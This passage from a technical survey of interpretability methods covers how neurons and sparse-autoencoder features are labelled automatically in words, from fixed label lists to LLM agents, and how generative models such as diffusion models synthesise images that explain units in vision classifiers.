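Someone has to describe an optimised image, such as the diagonals of feature 9984, in words before it becomes a claim about the model, and two people may describe it differently. Several methods automate this step, and they differ mainly in how free the language is. Some pick a label from a fixed list, while others have a language model write a sentence. Freer language can describe more closely what a unit does, but it is harder to check. For example, anyone can compute how well "cat" fits a unit if people have marked the pixels that show a cat, but "grass near animals" can't be checked this way because nobody has marked the pixels for it.

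### Labels from a fixed list

The method in *Network Dissection* required a labelled dataset, so Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) merged several collections of annotated photographs into one, called Broden. Most of its labels apply to specific pixels, and the rest, such as scenes and textures, apply to whole images. For example, a black pixel on a cat's front leg has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black".

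The method treats a channel as a crude detector and tests it against every label. It first runs all the Broden images through the network and finds the threshold Tₖ that channel k exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions. It then enlarges each activation map to the size of the image and marks the pixels above the threshold. If Mₖ(x) is the set of marked pixels in image x, and L_c(x) is the set that the annotators labelled with concept c, the score is

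IoU(k, c) = Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

This is intersection over union, the same overlap score as in the earlier example of cats and cars. The sums run over the images that have at least one label of c's category, such as "part" or "colour". The channel gets the label with the highest score if that score exceeds 0.04.

Even a score of 0.04 can be hard to reach, because the threshold limits the channel's mask to about 0.5 per cent of all positions. If a concept covers 5 per cent of the pixels, its score can't go much above 0.005/0.05, or 0.1, even if the channel never fires outside the concept. A concept that covers an eighth of all pixels could barely reach 0.04. The score therefore favours small or rare things over large and common ones such as sky.

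Bau and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether the method's labels described the image patches that most strongly activated each unit of an AlexNet trained on scenes. Among units that people could interpret, the workers accepted 71 per cent of these labels in the highest convolutional layer but only 37 per cent in the lowest. For labels written by people, the figures for the same layers were 91 and 82 per cent. The method's figure for the lowest layer is low mainly because Broden has few words for the simple patterns that early layers detect. Some disagreements are also about wording, as with one unit that the method labelled "crosswalk" and a person labelled "horizontal lines".

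Because the labels come from a fixed list, researchers can count them. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of one layer with 256 random directions at right angles to each other. The directions carry the same information as the units but matched 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts. In that layer at least, the individual units are more meaningful than arbitrary mixtures of them.

### Formulas built from labels

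Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the masks and the score but let explanations combine labels with AND, OR and NOT. There are far too many possible formulas to try them all, so they used beam search. The algorithm scores each label on its own and keeps the ten best. It then repeatedly extends the formulas it kept with an operator and another label, scores the results and keeps the ten best, up to a maximum length. For unit 483 of a scene classifier, "water" scores 0.14 and "river" 0.08. "Water OR river" scores 0.15, and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" scores 0.16.

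Beam search may miss the best formula because a label that scores poorly alone can be useful in combination. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) replaces it with a search that always finds the formula with the highest overlap.

The average best score rose from 0.059 for single labels to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten labels. Some rise was inevitable because the longer search still includes all the single labels, but individual cases show that the extra labels can correct a mistake. Network Dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", with a score of 0.05. The ten-label formula includes pitches, courts and baseball fields, excludes football fields, and scores 0.17. The unit apparently detects sports grounds, and "bullring" was the closest single label.

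Mu and Andreas read the formulas for 128 randomly chosen units and judged that 31 per cent were polysemantic. One of these formulas was "operating room OR castle OR bathroom". A formula does not show whether its parts belong together, so a person has to decide that "sink OR bathtub OR toilet" describes one idea and "operating room OR castle OR bathroom" does not.

Mu and Andreas also explained a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, using words and parts of speech as labels. One neuron responded when "man" occurred in the first sentence but not in the second, and pushed the network towards "contradiction". In this network, neurons with higher-scoring formulas tended to fire on inputs where the network was less accurate (a correlation of −0.60), whereas in the image classifier the correlation was weakly positive (0.31). They explain that a simple rule can't capture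 a task that needs reasoning, so a neuron that fits one is probably a shortcut. The network might therefore do better without some units that are easy to describe.

Formulas need pixel-level annotations, and according to *CoSy* the method mainly suits convolutional neurons. The original formulas also leave out weaker activations, which *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) aims to cover.

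### Any list of words, without annotations

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, did away with the annotators. Their method uses CLIP, which converts images and texts into vectors that are similar when the text fits the image. The inputs are the network, a set of unlabelled photographs and a list of words. For photograph i and word j, the method computes

Pᵢⱼ = Iᵢ · Tⱼ

where Iᵢ is CLIP's vector for the photograph and Tⱼ its vector for the word. The column of P for "dog" records how well "dog" fits each photograph. The method also records the unit's average activation on each photograph, and labels the unit with the word whose column resembles those activations most.

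Suppose a unit's activations are 5, 4, 0 and 0 on four photographs: a dog on a lawn, a dog on a sofa, an empty lawn and an empty sofa. The column for "dog" is high, high, low and low, while the column for "grass" is high, low, high and low. The "dog" column matches the unit's activations, even though nobody has marked the dogs in the photographs.

The labels depend heavily on how "resembles" is defined. Ordinary cosine similarity worked badly, probably because it gives too much weight to photographs that barely activate the unit. Oikarinen and Weng got the best results from a measure that concentrates on the photographs most likely to be among the unit's strongest and subtracts a penalty for words that fit everything. When the list was the 20,000 most common English words, some units of a ResNet-50 got labels such as "graduating" and "nursery". Labelling five layers took four minutes.

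The method averages each activation map into one number, which discards position, so it can't distinguish a unit that fired on the dog in an image from one that fired on the sofa. Oikarinen and Weng also report that the labels are sometimes too high-level for the unit.

### Captions in free language

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* presents MILAN, a method that describes a unit using the 15 images that excite it most, each with a mask marking the region where the unit fired. A captioning model then describes what these regions have in common. The paper reports the caption "the top boundaries of horizontal objects" for one unit, a description that a list of words would not contain.

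An obvious choice would be the caption d with the highest probability p(d | E), where E is the set of exciting regions. This is roughly the probability that a person would describe the regions in those words. The trouble is that bland captions fit almost everything. People could call the regions "animals" whether the unit responds to cows, to fur or to grass near animals. MILAN instead looks for the caption with the highest pointwise mutual information,

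pmi(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

where p(d) is the probability that a person would use the caption for any unit at all. Suppose that "animals" has a probability of 0.06 for these regions and 0.03 in general, and that "grass near animals" has 0.04 for these regions and 0.0004 in general. Raw probability favours "animals". But "animals" is only twice as likely for this unit as for others, and "grass near animals" is a hundred times as likely, so mutual information favours the specific caption.

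Applied as written, the formula also penalises common words like "the" and produces broken English. MILAN therefore multiplies log p(d) by 0.2 and considers only captions to which the captioning model assigns high probability. The factor of 0.2 weakens the correction considerably. In the example, "grass near animals" is 75 times rarer than "animals". The full formula would rank it above "animals" even if it were up to 75 times less probable for these regions, but with the factor of 0.2 the limit is about 2.4 times.

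Both probabilities come from models, which need training data. For MILAN, paid annotators described the image regions that excited each of 20,000 units from seven networks, with three people describing each unit. On networks it had not been trained on, MILAN's captions agreed with human ones somewhat better than captions chosen by raw probability did. The average similarity was 0.31 to 0.38 for MILAN and 0.27 to 0.34 for raw probability.

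Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, found that describing every neuron with the single word "depictions" matched the human annotations better than any method's actual descriptions, probably because annotators disagreed so much that a vague word was the safest guess. Small differences in agreement with these annotations are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another. The result also raises concern about a captioning model trained on them.

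Their own method, Describe-and-Dissect, trains nothing and connects three existing models:

1. The method collects the images that excite the unit most, together with crops of the regions where it fires. BLIP, an image captioning model, describes each of them separately.
2. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model, receives the captions and writes five candidate descriptions of what most of them share.
3. Stable Diffusion generates ten new images for each candidate, and the network under study processes all fifty. The winning candidate is the one whose images rank high in activation and resemble the original exciting images.

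The third step helps distinguish what a unit detects from what merely appears alongside it. For example, generated images of empty blue water can show whether a unit detects sharks or the water around them, if "blue water" is among the candidates.

In a user study, crowdworkers looked at the ten images that most strongly activated a neuron, rated four descriptions of them from 1 to 5, and chose the best. The study covered 1,000 neurons in two networks, with three workers per neuron.

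| Method | Chosen as best, ResNet-50 | Mean rating, ResNet-50 | Chosen as best, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 12.7% | 3.14 | 12.6% |
| MILAN | 13.3% | 3.21 | 13.3% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 23.1% | 3.67 | 19.4% |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 50.9% | 4.15 | 54.7% |

These differences are large, but the workers rated how well a description fitted ten images, which isn't quite the same as how well it fitted the neuron. A description that summarises all ten images well, water included, would get a high rating even if the neuron ignores water. Describe-and-Dissect had also selected the images itself. In a smaller test, adding the third step to the first two raised the mean rating only from 3.84 to 3.97, so most of the advantage seems to come from better captions. But when people see only the strongest natural examples, their ratings would hardly change even if the generated images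 had corrected a false description.

### An agent that runs its own experiments

Describe-and-Dissect runs the same test on every neuron, whereas Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, let a model choose the tests. Their agent, MAIA, consists of GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, and a set of tools it can call. MAIA writes a short program that uses these tools, revises its hypothesis based on the results, and repeats this until it is ready to give a description and a label.

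One of MAIA's tools returns the 15 ImageNet photographs that activate the unit most, and MAIA often starts with it. Others generate an image from a text prompt or edit an existing image. MAIA can generate a bow tie on a pet and another on a child, then compare the activations to test whether a unit responds to bow ties in general. It can also add antelope horns to a photograph of a horse, a combination unlikely to be found among natural images. Another tool passes images to a new instance of GPT-4V that has not been given the current hypothesis, to reduce the risk of confirmation bias.

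Rott Shaham and colleagues compared MAIA with MILAN on 100 units from each of three vision networks. GPT-4 turned the descriptions into prompts for an image generator, which produced images that should or should not excite the unit. MAIA's descriptions predicted the activations better than MILAN's in all three networks, and often about as well as those of human experts. The test may have favoured MAIA over MILAN, because MAIA had already experimented with generated images, while MILAN had only captioned photographs. The comparison with the human experts is fairer in this respect, because they used the same tools as MAIA.

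MAIA still needed people to steer it, since it was prone to confirmation bias and drew conclusions from too few images. Some of this may be due to its use of GPT-4V, which is now an old model. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) extends MAIA's tools and can use later models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA to label the features of sparse autoencoders in vision models, and prompts the agent for a conclusion after 25 rounds. The models it uses to run MAIA include smaller ones that run locally.

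### Explain, simulate and score

A language model's inputs are words rather than pixels, which makes them convenient for another language model to describe. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. Their procedure has three steps.

First, GPT-4 receives passages on which the neuron fires, with the activation for each token (a word or word fragment), and writes a short explanation. Then, given only the explanation and a passage, GPT-4 predicts the activation for each token, which Bills and colleagues call simulating the neuron. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Suppose the explanation is "references to prices" and the passage is "It cost ten dollars". If the simulation gives 0, 7, 5 and 9 for the four words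 and the true activations are 0, 6, 1 and 9, the simulation overestimates "ten" but is otherwise close, and the correlation is about 0.9.

"Language models can explain neurons in language models" used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL and scored each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. It reports that just over 1,000 explanations, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and that the vast majority scored poorly. GPT-4's explanations were also worse than those written by human contractors. GPT-4's explanations improved when it generated possible counterexamples and revised each explanation based on the neuron's activations on them.

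The poor scores could mean that GPT-4 explained the neurons badly, or that the neurons have no short explanation. OpenAI allows for both, and mentions that neurons may be polysemantic, with many meanings, or may represent concepts people have no word for. If polysemantic neurons are a large part of the problem, the same procedure should work better on the features of a sparse autoencoder.

### How sparse-autoencoder features get their labels

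According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues applied Bills and colleagues' procedure to sparse-autoencoder features and found them easier to explain than neurons or random directions. Automatic labelling thus served as evidence for sparse autoencoders as well as a way to use them, and later work on larger models adopted it. An autoencoder with 100,000 features is of little use if nobody knows what the features stand for, and no one can read the examples for that many.

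The standard method draws heavily on the work of Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran ten million tokens of web text through the model being studied and recorded when each feature fired. For each feature, they then gave Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model, 40 short excerpts with the active tokens marked and had it describe what the excerpts had in common.

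The choice of excerpts affects the label. If all 40 come from the feature's strongest activations, the label tends to be concise and specific but fits the weaker activations badly. If they come from the whole range, the label covers more of the feature's behaviour but can become too broad to be informative. Paulo and colleagues prefer the wider range, and note that a researcher who also tests labels only on the strongest activations would not notice how badly they fit the weaker ones.

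One estimate put the cost of labelling a million features with a Llama model at $200. Grading the labels is much more expensive. Even with cheaper alternatives to simulation, it would cost about $6,000 to $7,000 per million with the same model, and about ten times as much with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used the same pipeline on 540 features for about $50, of which $5 went on labels (about one cent each) and $45 on grading them (about eight cents each). Grading was again most of the cost, but each label cost far more than the estimate of $200 per million, so costs vary a great deal with the set-up.

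*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical pipeline, which samples documents from across a feature's range of activations, has a language model write a label of 10 to 20 tokens, and checks the label by simulation. Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each feature, publishes labels of this kind. One feature of a small model is labelled "references to pricing and costs", with a note that GPT-4o mini wrote the label using one of OpenAI's prompts. In autumn 2025 Neuronpedia refreshed its labels for Gemma Scope, a large collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models.

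Researchers who use such labels don't necessarily trust them. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) treats Neuronpedia's descriptions as a cross-check and its own automatic labels as "brief interpretability anchors". *SAEExplainer* (2026) argues that the main bottleneck is now writing good labels rather than finding features, and criticises existing methods for producing labels that are invented or too general. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that language models usually both write and grade the labels, so the grader can miss the same things as the writer. They instead have three models label each feature, compare the results, and direct human attention to suspicious cases. They distinguish three problems: labels that miss a surface pattern, such as a shared word ending; labels that miss the context, such as the topic or tone; and features whose examples have nothing in common,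 for which no label could be right.

Other researchers have changed how the label is produced. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, have an agent propose competing hypotheses and test them with prompts written for the purpose, much as MAIA does with images. They report that this produces better labels than a single attempt. *SAGE* (2025) also uses an agent. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, insert the feature's direction into a language model and fine-tune its later layers to describe the direction in words. Once trained, the model needs no example texts, and it works on features that were not part of the training. Neuronpedia reports that natural language autoencoders, which describe single activation vectors, can sometimes label features in a similar way.

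In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) depart from the trend towards freer language. They found free-text descriptions vague and inconsistent, so they replaced them with a small structured language that restores some of the strictness of logical formulas. On their benchmarks, the structured descriptions were as accurate as free text, and shorter. The main advantage of free language may therefore have been that it was not limited to Broden's vocabulary.

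### Searching and combining descriptions

It takes seconds to search 16,384 written labels for the ones that concern legal texts, but searching as many optimised images is impractical. Google's research group PAIR arranged the labelled features of one Gemma Scope autoencoder on a searchable map and could quickly see that many of them concern programming. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* used MILAN's captions to audit networks trained on images with blurred faces, and found units in them that respond to human faces.

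Such searches are fast and cheap enough to run on whole networks. Covering five layers in four minutes, or a million features for a few hundred dollars, takes much less time or money than using people would, even if grading multiplies the cost. Prices have also fallen. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, estimated in 2024 that labelling 1.5 million features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

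Descriptions are also easy to combine. Bills and colleagues converted their explanations into vectors, grouped similar ones and had GPT-4 name each group, according to a passage Willison quotes in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Boggust and colleagues used the structure of their descriptions to measure how the complexity of features changes from layer to layer. The last step of Describe-and-Dissect needs only candidate descriptions, so it can choose among those suggested by several other methods.

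However, a search only matches labels, so it finds a unit only if its label is right. If a search finds no unit for faces, the network may have none, or the method may have labelled them as something else.

### Limits of the vocabulary, the captioning model and the dataset

A unit in the scene classifier of Mu and Andreas responds to vertical rails. Broden has no label for vertical rails, and the best three-label formula for the unit was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". A person who looks at the images that activate it can guess the common element, but a search for "rails" would miss the unit, and a reader who has only the formula may well mistake the unit for a polysemantic one.

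Free captions do not need the list, but they are limited to descriptions the captioning model has learned to produce. MILAN described a unit for brass instruments as one for noodle dishes, presumably because its annotations contained few trumpets. It also left out cupcakes when describing a unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes. Language models have similar trouble with specialised material. When Neuronpedia labelled the neurons of a model trained only on Python code, the existing prompts produced "snippets of code", which is true of everything the model processes. Neuronpedia needed a new prompt written for Python to get labels that distinguished one neuron from another.

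Oikarinen and Weng measured how much the word list and the photographs affect the labels. They labelled the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier, where each neuron's correct label is the name of its class, and used a language model to rate how close in meaning each label was to the correct one.

| Photographs | List of words | Similarity to the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 20,000 common words | 0.37 |
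| Broden | 20,000 common words | 0.39 |
| ImageNet | 20,000 common words | 0.53 |
| ImageNet | Broden labels | 0.42 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet class names | 0.97 |

The method is nearly perfect when it uses ImageNet photographs and the class names as its list. With the list of 20,000 common words, switching from ImageNet to CIFAR-100 photographs lowers the score from 0.53 to 0.37. Changing the list makes an even larger difference, and the best result depends on the list containing the right answers. Nobody knows the right answers for a unit inside a network, so the lower rows overstate how well the method can be expected to work there.

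When the probing dataset doesn't match the data a network was trained on, the labels can each look sensible but be absurd as a set. Bai and colleagues applied Describe-and-Dissect to a network that classifies satellite images by land cover, and it labelled 42 per cent of the neurons in the last block "fishing". Removing these neurons left the accuracy unchanged, so they concluded that the neurons are irrelevant to the task. But the probing dataset combined satellite images with ordinary photographs from ImageNet and Broden, which the network had not been trained to classify. The neurons may respond to something in photographs of people fishing that never occurs in a satellite image. In that case the label would describe the photographs accurately but be unrelated to how the network classifies land cover.

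The dataset can also leave a unit without any label. In one Gemma autoencoder with 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found that 15 per cent never fired on their ten million tokens of web text. When they switched to text closer to the model's training data, only 1 per cent never fired. Their excerpts were only 32 tokens long, so they expect poor labels for features that depend on longer passages, though these labels look the same as any others.

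## Synthesised samples from generative models

Where a probing dataset leaves a unit with a poor label or none, a generative model can supply inputs that no dataset contains. Methods of this kind run much the same loop as feature visualisation, but they search among the inputs or controls of a pretrained generator instead of among pixels. With G for the generator, z for its input and f for the unit's activation, they look for

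z* = arg max f(G(z))

and show the reader the image G(z*). The weights of the generator and of the network under study both stay fixed. The gradient runs from the unit back to the image, then on through the generator to z, which may be random noise, a compressed code, or the vectors that stand for a text prompt.

### From hand-made priors to learned ones

The border with feature visualisation is not sharp. MACO, a feature visualisation method, doesn't search among pixels either. It changes the phases of waves, and a fixed formula turns them into an image. That formula is a kind of generator, though it contains very little information about photographs. The methods differ in the strength of their image priors. MACO's average spectrum rules out static but still allows an image covered in eyes, whereas a network trained on a million photographs makes most unphotographic images hard or impossible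 to reach. This section covers only generators that have learned to produce images from examples.

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, crossed this line early. They used a generator that rebuilds a photograph from its activations in one layer of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. Its training rewarded rebuilt images that were close to the original in pixels, that produced similar activations in CaffeNet, and that a second network could not tell from real photographs. To explain a unit, they searched for the code y that maximises

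f(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

with λ at 0.005, and kept each number in the code within a range typical of real photographs. A hand-made penalty therefore remained, but it applied to the code.

Codes from convolutional layers produced images of repeated fragments, while codes from a later, fully connected layer produced whole objects. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that each number in a convolutional code corresponds to only a small window of the image, so the search has to adjust every part of the image without information on whether it should contain one robin or four. They chose their settings by image quality, and found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognisable it was.

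The pretrained generator was also not fully independent of the network under study, because it had learned to invert CaffeNet. Its images were worse when Nguyen and colleagues used it on GoogLeNet, and worse still on a ResNet. It transferred well to an AlexNet trained on scenes, where one unit for television screens also responded to people on television. It generally produced poor images of faces.

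### DiG-IN and neuron counterfactuals

Later methods replace this generator with a diffusion model, usually Stable Diffusion, which has learned from a much larger and more varied collection of images. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, use a sampler that adds no randomness along the way, so the finished image depends only on the starting noise z_T, the encoded prompt C and the encoding ∅ of an empty prompt. (The sampler compares its predictions for the two prompts and exaggerates the difference, which makes the image follow the prompt more closely.) DiG-IN gives each time-step t its own copy of C and ∅, and optimises all of them together with the noise:

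max f(D(z₀(z_T, C₁, …, C_T, ∅₁, …, ∅_T)))

Here z₀ is the latent after the last time-step and D is the decoder. The prompt starts out as text, but after the first update its vectors need not correspond to any words.

To find a good starting point for its search, DiG-IN uses a model called CogAgent to list the objects in the five training images that activate each neuron most. Stable Diffusion then generates eight images for each object, and the search starts from the prompt whose images have the highest average activation. The method therefore still depends on natural examples, and it shares their limitations if none of the listed objects is close to what the neuron detects.

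The results can be more precise than a label. For two neurons in the last layer of an ImageNet classifier, the best starting word was "water", but images generated from that word activated them only weakly. After optimisation, the samples for these and two other water neurons each showed a different kind of water, and each neuron responded strongly only to its own kind. The optimised images in these examples also activated the neurons more than the best training images did. However, Augustin and colleagues show only one concept per neuron and don't aim to list them all, so a polysemantic unit like the cat-and-car unit 4e:55 might appear to have a single meaning.

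DiG-IN can also change a real photograph so that one neuron's activation rises or falls. The result is a neuron counterfactual. First, the method finds noise and empty-prompt vectors with which Stable Diffusion nearly reproduces the photograph. A segmentation model then marks the main object, giving a mask S that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. With x̂ for the original photograph, x for the new one, z for its latent and E for the encoder that turns pixels into latents, the search maximises

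f(x) − w₁‖S ⊙ (z − E(x̂))‖² − w₂‖S ⊙ (x − x̂)‖²

where the first penalty uses a smaller version of the mask to fit the latent. The penalties discourage changes to the object and leave the background free. To lower the activation, the method reverses the sign of f.

Augustin and colleagues applied this to neurons that earlier researchers had labelled "spurious", meaning that they respond to something that merely accompanies the class. For a photograph of a fiddler crab, raising one such neuron's activation strengthened the sandy background, and lowering it removed the sand. The crab hardly changed, but the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" rose and fell with the sand. In another case, they started from a picture of a fireboat and raised the activation along a direction associated with great white sharks. The surface of the water changed and no shark appeared, but the classifier labelled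 the picture "great white shark".

Augustin and colleagues also measured the share of each neuron's response that fell outside the object in the edited images. It was 0.77 to 0.86 for four spurious neurons and 0.31 to 0.50 for four neurons that were supposed to detect the object. They point out that the method pushes changes into the background, which raises the share in both groups. That doesn't explain the gap between the groups, though eight neurons are a small sample.

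The earlier researchers used a "feature attack", which changes pixels directly to raise a neuron's activation. It reached higher activations than DiG-IN, but mostly by adding artificial patterns, and it tended to lower the classifier's confidence in the class. DiG-IN added recognisable sand or dry grass and raised the confidence. Augustin and colleagues show this with example images but give no overall figures. If the result holds more widely, the artificial patterns probably excite the neuron but not the other units that respond to real sand. DiG-IN's sample would then be a better guide to how the network processes a photograph, despite its lower activation. A diffusion model still does not entirely remove the risk of adversarial images, and DiG-IN also averages its objective over noisy random crops, much as MACO does.

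### DEXTER, a prompt that people can read

After optimisation, DiG-IN's prompt is a set of vectors that nobody can read. DiffExplainer, an earlier method from 2024, has the same drawback because it steers a diffusion model with a soft prompt, which consists of learned vectors instead of words. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with DiffExplainer, keeps the prompt in ordinary words throughout.

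DEXTER starts with a sentence that has up to six blanks, such as "a picture of a … with … and …". BERT, which has been trained to predict missing words, fills them in. On its own, BERT would predict likely words regardless of the network under study, so DEXTER puts one extra vector p of 768 numbers in front of the sentence. The optimiser changes only this vector, which corresponds to no word but affects which words BERT predicts.

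For blank i, BERT outputs a list of scores lᵢ, one for each item in its vocabulary. Simply taking the highest score would stop the gradient, since a small change in the scores usually leaves the chosen word as it is. DEXTER uses the Gumbel-softmax instead. It adds random noise gᵢ to the scores and picks the highest, which gives a vector oᵢ with a 1 for the chosen word and zeros elsewhere. In the backward pass, it treats the choice as if it had been the smooth function

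softmax((lᵢ + gᵢ)/τ)

with the temperature τ at 1. The prompt thus always contains real words, but the optimiser still gets a gradient. This is one way around the gap between "sofa" and "couch" that makes it so hard to optimise text.

Stable Diffusion encodes prompts with CLIP, so the chosen words must then be converted to CLIP's vocabulary, which has 49,408 items and only partly overlaps with BERT's. A translation matrix M has a row for each BERT item and a column for each CLIP item, with a 1 wherever the two match. Multiplying oᵢ by M gives the same word in CLIP's numbering. If CLIP has no such word, the row is all zeros and the product carries no meaning, so the optimiser learns to avoid that word.

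Stable Diffusion generates an image from the finished prompt, and the network under study processes it. The activation loss adds up one term for each selected unit k:

L_act = Σₖ ℓ(nₖ)

with ℓ(nₖ) = −nₖ for a unit inside the network and ℓ(nₖ) = −log nₖ for a class, where nₖ is the class's probability. Optimising probabilities tends to spoil pixel-based images, but this may be less of a problem with a generator that mostly produces whole objects.

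In practice this loss hardly worked. The gradient has to travel back through the classifier, the diffusion model and two text models, and by the time it reached p it was too small. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore gave BERT a target closer to hand. For each blank, DEXTER stores a pseudo-label yᵢ, the word with the lowest activation loss so far, and rewards BERT for predicting it. The total loss is

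L = Σₖ ℓ(nₖ) − Σᵢ log s(i, yᵢ)

where s(i, yᵢ) is the probability that BERT gives to the stored word in blank i. DEXTER averages the losses for each word so that one lucky image doesn't decide the matter. Suppose that the stored word is "tree", with a loss of 1.8, and that "sea" has produced losses of 1.0, 2.4 and 1.4. The average for "sea" is 1.6, so it replaces "tree".

Carnemolla and colleagues generated 100 images from each finished prompt and counted how many the classifier assigned to the right class. Adding pseudo-labels raised the average over 30 classes from 12 to 75 for prompts with several blanks, and from 24 to 44 for prompts with one blank. The search may therefore depend more on trying words and storing the good ones than on the gradient from the classifier. For the class "patio", the stored words went from "head" and "book" through "tree", "window" and "house" to "courtyard",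 "terrace" and finally "patio".

In the last stage, DEXTER collects 50 images that the classifier assigns to the class, and GPT-4o mini describes each in one sentence. A second instance of GPT-4o mini uses all the captions to write a report on which attributes the classifier seems to use and whether the class is biased. The reader gets a written description with synthesised samples as evidence. Optimising the prompt takes about ten minutes per class, and the images and report take another 15 seconds.

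### What DEXTER's samples and reports revealed

For half of the 30 test classes, annotators had judged all five of the classifier's most important features to be spurious. For the other half, all five were "core", meaning they concerned the object itself. The table gives the average percentage of generated images that the classifier assigned to the intended class.

| Source of the prompt | Spurious classes | Core classes |
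|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.1 | 86.4 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 |
| Captions from DiffExplainer | 33.2 | 47.7 |
| DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 |

For core classes, DEXTER's prompts are barely better than the class name. They help when the classifier relies on surroundings that the name leaves out, as with "dog sled", where none of the five main features includes a sled. But results for individual classes vary so widely (a standard deviation of 31 points for DEXTER's spurious classes) that the averages are only a rough guide.

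Carnemolla and colleagues then asked 100 crowdworkers to compare images from DEXTER and DiffExplainer with photographs that had a heatmap marking the region important to a feature. For each generated image, the workers chose what kind of similarity they saw, if any. DEXTER did better on conceptual features such as meaning and context, and DiffExplainer on perceptual ones such as shape, colour and texture. Workers also chose "none" less often for DEXTER. The overall difference was statistically significant, though not by a wide margin (χ² = 15.36, p = 0.032).

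This result fits how the two methods work, since a prompt made of words tends to lead to things that have names, while a soft prompt can move towards a texture that no word describes. Some units do respond to texture, so the result does not make DEXTER the better explainer in general. The workers also judged similarity to a heatmap, which only estimates where the feature responds.

In another test, Carnemolla and colleagues used the optimised words to find groups of images on which a classifier does badly. In the Waterbirds dataset, most water birds appear on water and most land birds on land, so a classifier can learn the background instead of the bird. DEXTER found "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for land birds, and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for water birds. CLIP then sorted the images by their similarity to these words, which separated birds in their usual surroundings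 from those in unusual ones. The researchers trained a new classifier to do well on every group.

Its accuracy on the worst group was 90.5 per cent, compared with 62.6 for ordinary training and 92.4 for LADDER, the best competing method. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and few of the blond people are men, accuracy on the worst group rose from 47.7 to 91.3 per cent, compared with 90.4 for the best competing method. Overall accuracy fell by three to five points. Carnemolla and colleagues call DEXTER data-free, but only the step that finds the words works without data. The later steps need the images and their class labels.

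The researchers tested the written reports on a harder task, using classifiers trained to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties. One classifier's training set was balanced, and the other's had too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. Crowdworkers who had been told about the imbalance rated how well each report identified whether it was present. The averages were 4.2 and 4.1 out of 5 for the two classes of the biased classifier, and 3.9 for both classes of the balanced one.

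The reports are less convincing than their ratings. The report on the biased younger class mentions skin tone and idealised facial features before gender, and then says only that a "slight focus" on men could suggest a bias. The researchers had introduced only a gender bias. The ratings do not show how often readers would have identified this bias without being told about it.

### Varying one unit at a time

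Another approach shows how an image changes as one unit's activation rises, instead of searching for a best image. *Linking in Style* (Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube, 2024) does this with StyleGAN-XL, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains an image generator against a second network, which is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. StyleGAN-XL computes each image from a style code w, and small changes in w tend to produce gradual, meaningful changes in the image, such as longer ears.

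Wehrheim and colleagues generated 5,000 images for each of several classes, recorded the activation vector r of each image in a ResNet-50's second-to-last layer, and fitted a linear map from activations to style codes:

w ≈ Ar + b

To explain a unit, the method takes the activations for one image, varies that unit between its lowest and highest observed values, and generates an image at each step. Varying one unit changed the size of the caps in several classes of fungi. Varying others changed colour or apparent gender.

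The layer has 2,048 units, too many to inspect by eye, so Wehrheim and colleagues measured the changes automatically. For dogs, a segmentation model marks nine parts such as ears, legs and snout, and the method records each part's area, brightness, smoothness, angle and elongation. To see whether a unit changes one part or many, they compute a sparsity score for the list x of k changes:

s = (√k − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√k − 1)

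where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the changes' sizes and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With nine parts, a unit that changes only the ears scores 1, and a unit that changes all nine equally scores 0. Most units had fairly low scores and a few had very high ones, including units for long legs and larger eyes. Changes to the snout, ears and head often went together.

They also passed the altered images back through the classifier. Some single units changed the probability of a class by more than 0.15 on average, and a few did so for several breeds, but none had this effect on Border Collies. This connects a unit to both the classifier's output and a visible attribute, which an image of maximum activation can't do on its own.

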